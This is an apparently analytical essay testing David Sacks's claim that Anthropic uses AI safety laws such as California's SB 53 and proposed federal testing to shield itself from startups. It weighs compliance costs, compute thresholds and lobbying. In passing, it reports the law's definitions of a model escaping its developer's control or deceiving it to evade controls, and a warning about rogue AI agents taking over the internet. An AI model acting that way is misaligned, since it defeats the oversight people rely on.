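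Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after six months of negotiation. Technology lobbyists used that time to bring it closer to SB 53, arguing that state laws should match, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reported that a requirement for outside audits was dropped during the negotiations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version.

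The negotiations are better evidence for Sacks's accusation than the June vote. Anthropic helped shape SB 53, which became the model for New York's law, so some of the company's preferences ended up in that law even though it had not led the campaign there. But this influence was over what the law requires, and it made the law milder.

Anthropic was more active in Illinois. In April 2026 the legislature was considering two rival bills. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability even if their models caused 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state governments, told Fortune (2026) that a good law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported the other bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety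 plans.

The bill that passed was a third one, SB 315, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. It follows the California and New York laws and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, was among the advocates who helped shape it. James Hartmann, a lobbyist for Anthropic, testified in favour, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026), and lawmakers amended the bill to meet some of the company's concerns. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect a developer's confidential information. They also addressed concerns from Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

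OpenAI also supported SB 315. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", which means trying to set national policy through a series of state laws while Congress is deadlocked. If lobbying for similar frontier laws in several states is a capture strategy, OpenAI has openly described having one. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. That margin makes it hard to argue that any one company's support was decisive.

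Anthropic is now asking for more than these laws require. Fernandez told WIRED (2026) that transparency and self-reporting "are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal. If Massachusetts passed it with Anthropic as its only big corporate supporter, Sacks would have a stronger case than he had in 2025. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws by late October 2026.

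### "A key role"

Anthropic has claimed a larger part in the state laws over time. In October 2025 Amodei said only that the company supported SB 53 and had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption. In January 2026 he wrote that it had helped to craft the California and New York laws, and in October 2026 that it had "played a key role in SB53 (and other state laws)".

Anthropic's incentives had also changed. In October 2025 the White House was accusing it of causing the state laws, so it had reason to play down its role. A year later AI safety advocates were accusing it of being too weak on regulation, so it had reason to claim credit. Politico had published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was weaker than a rival House bill and might make it harder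 to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

Even allowing for this, Amodei's statement is a real concession. It settles the question of influence in Sacks's favour, at least for SB 53, and Anthropic can no longer claim that it merely supported the bill. But several people can each play a key role in the same law. Wiener wrote SB 53, the safety groups campaigned for it, Newsom's experts recommended the approach and Newsom signed it. The law might well have failed if any of them had refused, but it is harder to say that with confidence about Anthropic.

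Someone who agrees with Sacks could argue, with some justification, that the safety groups and Anthropic belong to the same network, so the groups' work should count as the company's. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic, and his philanthropy gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047. But a shared funder is weak evidence that Anthropic directs the groups' work. They backed a tougher version of SB 1047 than Anthropic would accept, and the advocates who attacked its leaked draft were plainly not taking instructions from the company.

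Anthropic's influence may be easier to see in how moderate the laws are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the heaviest state proposals on frontier AI failed while more moderate ones became law. Anthropic pushed for a milder bill on SB 1047 and probably on SB 53, but Newsom and the rest of the industry also wanted milder laws.

### The moratorium

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. Amodei criticized the moratorium in his op-ed the next month, and Anthropic lobbied senators against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Anthropic said in its October statement that the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative".

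The vote makes the result look more one-sided than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats and needed 50 votes (with the vice president to break a tie), so a few defections were enough to defeat the moratorium. A fairly small push could therefore have mattered, which helps Sacks's case.

But other people were pushing much harder. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the moratorium, and so had 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn first agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years, then withdrew and led the effort to remove the ban. She worried about children online and about musicians in Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers' voices from imitation. A Republican senator was far more likely to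 listen to her, or to a Republican governor, than to an AI company whose chief executive had supported Kamala Harris.

So Anthropic was one of many opponents of the moratorium, and probably not a decisive one. If opposing it made Anthropic responsible for the state regulatory frenzy, then Blackburn and 17 Republican governors would be responsible too, and Sacks has not accused them of it.

### Lobbying and election money

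Anthropic reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, roughly the same as OpenAI, while Meta reported more than $26 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including chips and government contracts for Anthropic and many subjects other than AI for Meta. They exclude state lobbying, so they indicate each company's political resources but not what it spent on SB 53.

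The difference in election money is larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state AI rules and said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Also in August, Meta put $20 million into a separate super PAC for California races.

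Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, compared Leading the Future to a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. More than 150 New York parents supported the bill in a letter asking Hochul to sign it.

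Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is a lot of money, but less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had already raised. The donation came months after Newsom signed SB 53 and Sacks made his accusation, so it can't have caused the laws he was complaining about. It could affect later laws, and anyone repeating the accusation today could reasonably cite it.

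Opponents of the state laws had more money and still lost in all three states, though they won concessions in New York. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network and other technology trade groups fought the Illinois bill, for example. Neither side's money seems to explain very well why legislators wanted these laws. Polls showed that the public was uneasy about AI, and politicians rarely lose votes by requiring the world's richest companies to publish safety plans.

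### What the White House did about state laws

After the Senate vote, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, with Sacks at his side. The order, as quoted in the National Law Review, created a task force in the Justice Department "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. It called for Congress to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and data centres.

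Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Congress had not done so when Illinois acted in July.

The administration did little to carry out its threats at first. By mid-June 2026 it had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. However, Engine notes that the Justice Department had joined an existing lawsuit against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

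The order may have discouraged some states. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years, which could explain a drop of up to four states. Brennen found no simple pattern by party or by how much broadband money a state stood to lose. He thought the order might have had more effect on what states chose to regulate, since many turned to child safety and data centres.

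Federal pressure may also have encouraged the laws that Sacks most disliked. Brennen and colleagues wrote that the push for a moratorium on state AI laws "appears to have kick-started" strong bills in several Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. The push can't have started the RAISE Act, which Gounardes and Bores introduced in March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared in the House. But it could have helped them pass the bill in June, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium.

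Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* makes the related argument, about Illinois, that the longer Washington fails to regulate AI, the more room states have to pass stronger laws, which raise the standard expected of any later federal law. Both Hochul and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, gave federal inaction as a reason for signing. That explanation fits the order of events, although as Democrats they had an interest in blaming a Republican government. A federal law with modest transparency rules and preemption, passed in early 2025, would probably have prevented most of the frontier legislation that followed.

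Anthropic has since made its support for preemption conditional. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Sacks can fairly hold the company partly responsible for preserving state laws on those terms, but Anthropic's objection is far from enough to stop Congress from agreeing on its own law.

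## Do the laws Anthropic backs burden startups?

Sacks's accusation depends on the laws hurting startups more than they hurt Anthropic. SB 53 is the best law to check, because Anthropic helped design it and New York and Illinois followed it. Almost all startups have no obligations under it, and the few that train very large models have fairly light ones. Sacks's argument is stronger for laws that could come next, including a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 with a compute threshold a tenth of SB 53's.

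### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, and affiliates are companies under the same control, so a small frontier developer owned by Google would count as large.

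Every frontier developer has four main duties, whatever its revenue:

- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.
- It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
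- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
- It must not silence or punish employees responsible for these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it must tell them their rights.

These duties are lighter than they may sound, and a typical startup could go years without having anything to report. A risk is catastrophic only if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Most critical safety incidents involve actual death or injury. The main exception is a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer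 to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Large frontier developers have more to do. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and use outside assessors. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Their reports on new models must summarise the risk assessments, and they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

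Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes them the same way. A smaller frontier developer that never published its short report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53. It could still be sued by an employee it had punished for speaking up. If the employee showed that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court could also award the employee's legal fees.

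Amodei therefore overstated the exemption when he said, in a statement Anthropic posted in October 2025, that the law "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M". A startup with no revenue still has the four basic duties once it trains a large enough model. He was right about the expensive duties and the fines, which matter most to a small company. Anthropic was more careful when it introduced its SB 53 framework, shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and said the law spared smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens".

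Congress could make Amodei's version true. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, so developers with less revenue would have none of a frontier developer's duties.

### Three companies

One can compare the laws' burden on a hypothetical app maker that sells a legal research tool built on Claude, a hypothetical startup with $10 million in revenue that trains its own model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and Anthropic.

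| Under SB 53 | App maker | Startup with its own large model | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | No | Short report | Report with risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of internal risks | No | No | Yes |
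| Maximum civil penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation |

The app maker has no duties because it has not trained a frontier model. It could pay a little indirectly if Anthropic raised prices to cover its compliance costs. There does not seem to be a public estimate of what SB 53 costs any one developer. If it cost Anthropic $10 million a year, that would be about 0.015% of sales at the $65 billion annual revenue rate it had reached by August 2026. An app maker that spends $2 million a year on Claude would then pay roughly $300 more.

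The second startup has to do some paperwork, but it has already spent far more on chips. If each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the training run costs about $100 million. Suppose the startup then spends $500,000 on lawyers and staff time for its report, incident procedure and notices to employees. That would be annoying for a young company, but it is 0.5% of the cost of training, and much of the work would not recur.

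Anthropic has the most duties under the law and can most easily afford them. At its August revenue rate, it earns the maximum fine in about eight minutes. The legislature also noted in the statute that the major developers were already publishing the required frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds less to Anthropic's costs than the number of duties suggests.

Anthropic could therefore gain from even a small burden on its competitors, but most of the competitors that bear the full burden are very large companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet the revenue test and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft alongside Anthropic. Having to publish a safety plan is unlikely to drive any of them out of the market.

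### Sacks's best case

Sacks could accept all of this and still object that SB 53 is only one law. A startup that sells its product nationwide has to find out which state laws apply to it, even if most don't. If a lawyer charged $5,000 to check each state's AI rules, checking all fifty states would cost $250,000. That is negligible for Anthropic, but it is perhaps two engineers' salaries for a company of ten people.

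Most of that cost would come from laws on subjects where Anthropic did not lead, such as chatbots, deepfakes and hiring. The laws on frontier models are few and similar. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and CSIS found that the main state bills share a core requirement to publish safety frameworks.

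The state laws differ in detail. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois requires a yearly audit. A developer can mostly handle this by following the strictest rule everywhere. California's SB 53 also reduces some of the duplication. It bars the state's cities from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

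Sacks also worries that the thresholds are fixed while the industry changes. At $3 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $83 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $10 million after six years, and many ordinary startups could afford it. They would then have SB 53's basic duties, but not the expensive ones unless their revenue had also grown.

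California anticipated this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, taking into account how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it. But the legislature would have to pass an amendment to raise the threshold, and it seems at least as likely to extend the law. The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An investor could therefore reasonably expect the burden on startups to grow.

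The revenue threshold also protects fewer startups than it once did. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that developing a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars, and that a handful of promising startups could arguably reach the threshold soon. Those startups are also the most likely to compete with Anthropic. They could afford lawyers, but they support Sacks's accusation better than "the startup ecosystem" in general does.

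### What privacy law did to small companies

Good evidence shows that technology rules can hurt small companies. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

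The privacy law also helped large companies, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside firms websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these firms for European visitors, and the market was 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

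*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that venture deals in European technology companies fell relative to deals in American ones after the law took effect. This is the best evidence for Sacks's claim that regulation can deter investors.

These results don't transfer easily to SB 53. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app company, and gives small firms only minor relief. Its fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, and many companies had to redesign their products to comply. SB 53 places its full duties on perhaps eight companies and creates no liability for their customers. A website could protect itself from liability under the GDPR by replacing a little-known advertising firm with Google, but a bank gains no protection under SB 53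 by choosing Claude over a startup's model. The studies are much more relevant to state laws that cover every company with a chatbot.

There is also some evidence that companies avoid growing past a threshold. American accounting rules once exempted companies from some costly requirements if their publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that some companies stayed small on purpose, for example by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. An AI company with $490 million in revenue has less reason to do this, because even if a safety framework cost it $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of its revenue.

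### The 10^25 bill

In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he called "Anthropic-written". He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected to the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's.

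Sacks was right about who wrote the draft that Politico had published the day before. A spokesperson defended it as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer reply. He said Anthropic had turned a policy framework it published in June into legislative language and shared it with a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted and criticised the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

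*Policy on the AI Exponential* is the best guide to which companies Anthropic wants the law to cover. In it, Anthropic proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This exempts both the app maker and the startup with $10 million in revenue and a $100 million training run, so the proposal would burden small frontier developers less than SB 53 does.

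If the draft keeps the financial test, Sacks's warning about startups is mostly wrong. Cimino's account suggests that the draft does keep it, though he also said it left out some of what Anthropic wants. Without the test, Sacks would be right to worry, because 10^25 operations cost about $8 million at $3 per chip-hour, which many venture-backed companies can afford.

Even with the test, the "most of Silicon Valley" claim could in a sense come true. As computing gets cheaper, more established technology companies with large AI sales will train a model above 10^25 operations, even if it is far from the frontier. Those companies would be large, but they might have to pay to comply with rules meant for far more dangerous models. The $1 billion spending test would also cover a startup that had raised a great deal of money and sold almost nothing.

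Beyond what SB 53 requires, covered companies would need a stronger security programme, regular reports on their overall risks and a review by an independent evaluator. Stanciuc reported that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would not need a licence, and Hashim wrote that Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI argued they would end up competing to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bullock meant this as a criticism, but cheap and undemanding audits would also keep costs down for smaller companies, which makes it harder to argue that the bill would be as burdensome as Sacks fears.

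The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not child safety or civil rights laws. That would partly provide the single national standard Sacks has asked for. Cimino said Anthropic would revise this part to make clearer that states keep a role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators, so the final version may do less to replace differing state laws.

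EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks returned to the threshold on 30 November. He argued that 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

### How much compute the frontier uses

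Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that weakened this comparison. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better training methods had contributed more than extra compute to recent progress.

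Most Claude models, then, used more compute than a threshold of 10^25, but less than ten times as much. Lawmakers who want to cover the most capable models have a good reason to choose a number nearer to 10^25 than to 10^27.

Kaplan's statement is more awkward in the case of SB 53. The law's reporting duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so if California counts operations as Kaplan does, the law may not require Anthropic to publish a report on most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway. But it knew its own compute figures when it endorsed SB 53, and outsiders didn't, so a skeptic could suspect that it deliberately supported a threshold that would miss most of its own models and catch those of a competitor that uses more compute.

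The June framework is good evidence against that suspicion, because in it Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25, which is more likely to include its own models. A company exploiting the gap would have had good reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

Kaplan's point about training methods also gives Sacks a better argument than the one he made. If a startup can now build an excellent model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a lower threshold covers the kind of efficient newcomer that might threaten Anthropic. But the startup's model might also be as dangerous as a large company's, so lawmakers would need a better reason to exempt it than that its training used less computing power.

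LawAI told California's expert group that compute was an excellent first filter but worked best with exemptions, tiered duties and tests of what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) went further, arguing that rules should depend on features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, rather than features of a model. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches, and the financial threshold provides nearly all of the protection for startups. Sacks would protect more small companies by insisting on a high financial threshold than by raising the compute threshold to 10^27, which would exempt most of Anthropic's own models.

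### Open-weight models

In July 2026 Sacks separately charged that restricting open-weight models would protect Anthropic from competition. His examples were Cursor and Thinking Machines, which had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He is right about the economics. A company that can download a good model and run it on its own machines doesn't have to pay Anthropic's prices, and the risk of losing customers limits what Anthropic can charge those who stay.

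Whether Anthropic wants to restrict these models is less clear. Its published summary of the June framework has no separate rule for them. On a podcast in July 2025, Amodei said that whether a model is open is a "red herring" and that he cared about how good a competing model was. He might have a reason to play down a competitor's advantage, but his comments don't amount to asking for a ban.

SB 53 treats open and closed models fairly evenly. Developers have to describe how they secure "unreleased" model weights, so a company that releases its weights has no duty to guard them afterwards. A startup that adapts someone else's model should not be covered either, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used. Cursor, for example, would not become one by fine-tuning Kimi unless its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

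Anthropic's federal proposal could be harder on open models than on closed ones. Cimino said the aim was to let a court block a model that has "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". Anthropic can update Claude's safeguards or cut off a user, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, sometimes with a little extra training. A closed model could therefore pass this test while an open model with the same hacking ability fails it.

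This rule would help Anthropic, but it could also be justified. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which is a good reason to treat it more strictly if it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The argument is much weaker for a model that only writes decent code more cheaply than Claude. The blocking power in the leaked draft covers only imminent risks of mass injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so it wouldn't apply to most open-weight models.

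Anthropic's campaign for tighter chip export controls probably affects open-weight competition more than any of these laws. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models, and they would find it harder to train new ones with fewer American chips. Anthropic defends the controls on national security grounds, and they would also hold back closed Chinese models. But they would slow some of the company's cheapest competitors, and American startups that build on open Chinese models would have fewer good ones to choose from.

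## Would federal testing or an agreed slowdown protect the leading companies?

In October 2025, Sacks and Anthropic were arguing about laws that mostly made AI companies publish documents. In 2026, Anthropic went further and asked for a law that could keep a dangerous model off the market and a way for the leading companies to slow down together. Either could protect Anthropic from competition far better than SB 53 does, so these proposals are a harder test of Sacks's accusation.

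### Approval before release

Pre-deployment testing means the government or an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. It becomes an approval system when a bad result can stop the release. In an essay on 10 June 2026, Amodei proposed such a system, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Under the plan Anthropic released with the essay, third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

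Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

There are some good reasons to think federal testing would protect the leading companies. Suppose a testing office can evaluate ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. After two years, ten models are waiting, and the next applicant waits a year for a decision. An established company can keep selling its older models in the meantime, but a startup that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need another $120 million to survive. The fixed cost of the test would also be hardest for small companies to afford.

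Approval also gives officials more discretion than disclosure does, because there is no reliable way yet to measure whether a model is safe enough, while anyone can check whether a company has published a safety plan. An official could hold a newcomer to a stricter standard without noticing, especially if most of the available experts used to work for the market leaders.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* draws an analogy to the makers of new drugs designing the approval process for generic copies and making it so expensive that no generics reach the market. In practice, American law has let generic makers skip most clinical trials since 1984 if they show that the copy acts in the body like the original, and generics now fill about nine in ten prescriptions. But Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work in 1962, 22 years before it created this easier route. An approval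 system can be made easier for later entrants, but an AI startup could not wait that long for lawmakers to change it.

### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks and Amodei argued about this in August 2026, after Gavin Baker repeated a rumour on Sacks's podcast. Kahn reported that Baker said "multiple people I trust" had heard Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic". Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself.

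Baker backed down slightly on 15 August, when he thanked Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, for "setting the record straight". He added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. The remark is second-hand and Baker did not name his sources, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants from regulation.

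Amodei replied to Baker's broader argument the same day. He said it was "a false choice" to think that society must either concentrate AI in a few companies through regulation or distribute it widely. He accepted that regulation can concentrate power but said whether it does depends on the rules. As a crude analogy, he said courts can seem stuffy and elitist, yet they protect vulnerable people much better than a mob. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power anyway because the best models need so much computing power.

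He also wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53's exemptions and a testing process that Anthropic had advocated to the White House and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that evaluates AI models. The process would test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier.

Sacks answered that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI". The DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles) is the state office that issues driving licences and is notorious for slow queues. He said that waiting for approval would delay models while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks's side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

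Kahn replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow plenty of rules. He said the rules are probably easier for big chains to obey but leave the public better off. His example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all regulation ends in monopoly, but it is less useful for predicting how many AI companies would survive an approval system, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

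Sacks's argument about China was weaker. Kahn noted that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Since 2023 China has also made companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator, which is mostly concerned with political content. These constraints differ from the ones Amodei wants, but Chinese developers are used to asking regulators for permission.

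### Whether stricter frontier tests help challengers

Amodei's argument holds for a company content to stay behind the frontier. Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and a challenger matches it on 1 May. Without tests, the leader has the market to itself for four months. If frontier models need a two-month test and models behind the frontier need only two weeks, the leader releases its model on 1 March and the challenger on 15 May, so the leader's head start shrinks to two and a half months.

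But a challenger that builds a better model than the leader's would also be at the frontier, so it would face the full two-month test just as it was about to take the leader's customers. The leader could use that time to respond. A rule like this narrows the leader's advantage but doesn't make the leader any easier to overtake.

A test before release may also hurt the leading company less than Amodei suggests. The company would lose sales during the wait, but it could still use the new model internally to help build the next one. When AI writes most of a laboratory's code, this internal use is a large part of the model's value.

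The proposal that Anthropic published in June also differs from the one Amodei described in August. It covers models above a fixed compute threshold if their developers are large enough, so a large company would still need the test for a model that was a year out of date. It exempts small companies based on their finances, regardless of how advanced their models are. Amodei was therefore right that Anthropic's plan spares small challengers, but his August argument fits a threshold that moves with the frontier better than it fits the fixed one Anthropic proposed.

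### What an agreed slowdown would do to competition

The companies could also agree to improve their models more slowly. This slowdown could work like a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit what they sell or to raise prices. The leaders would spend less on training without fear of losing customers to each other.

A slowdown would also help protect the leading companies from everyone else, but only if challengers had to slow down too. Suppose the leaders' models score 100 on some scale, a challenger's scores 80, and all of them gain 20 points a year, so the challenger is one year behind. If only the leaders slow down, to 10 points a year, the challenger catches up in two years. If everyone slows to 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points, which puts the challenger two years behind instead of one.

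In his August post, Amodei said Anthropic preferred to slow only the very best models, without constraining companies that were catching up. This would be generous to competitors, including developers of open-weight models. But Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic had warned earlier in the summer that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". The two statements are consistent if competitors can catch up but must slow down once they do. The leaders would then lose their lead, but no competitor could quickly overtake them.

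### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The slowdown proposal came partly from the companies' employees. In late July 2026, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed this distinction and complained that many opponents ignored it.

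Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem that concerned the letter's signers: no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In an early count, the three largest groups of signers were 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, so Anthropic's staff were heavily over-represented for the company's size.

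Some of the signers worked for companies that were trying to catch up. They included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which Sacks himself cited as an example of a challenger. Schulman signed for himself and not for Thinking Machines, but he had little reason to support a scheme to keep his company behind.

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its competitors did, and he called for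 democratic countries to agree on safety standards. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national testing law that could block unsafe models.

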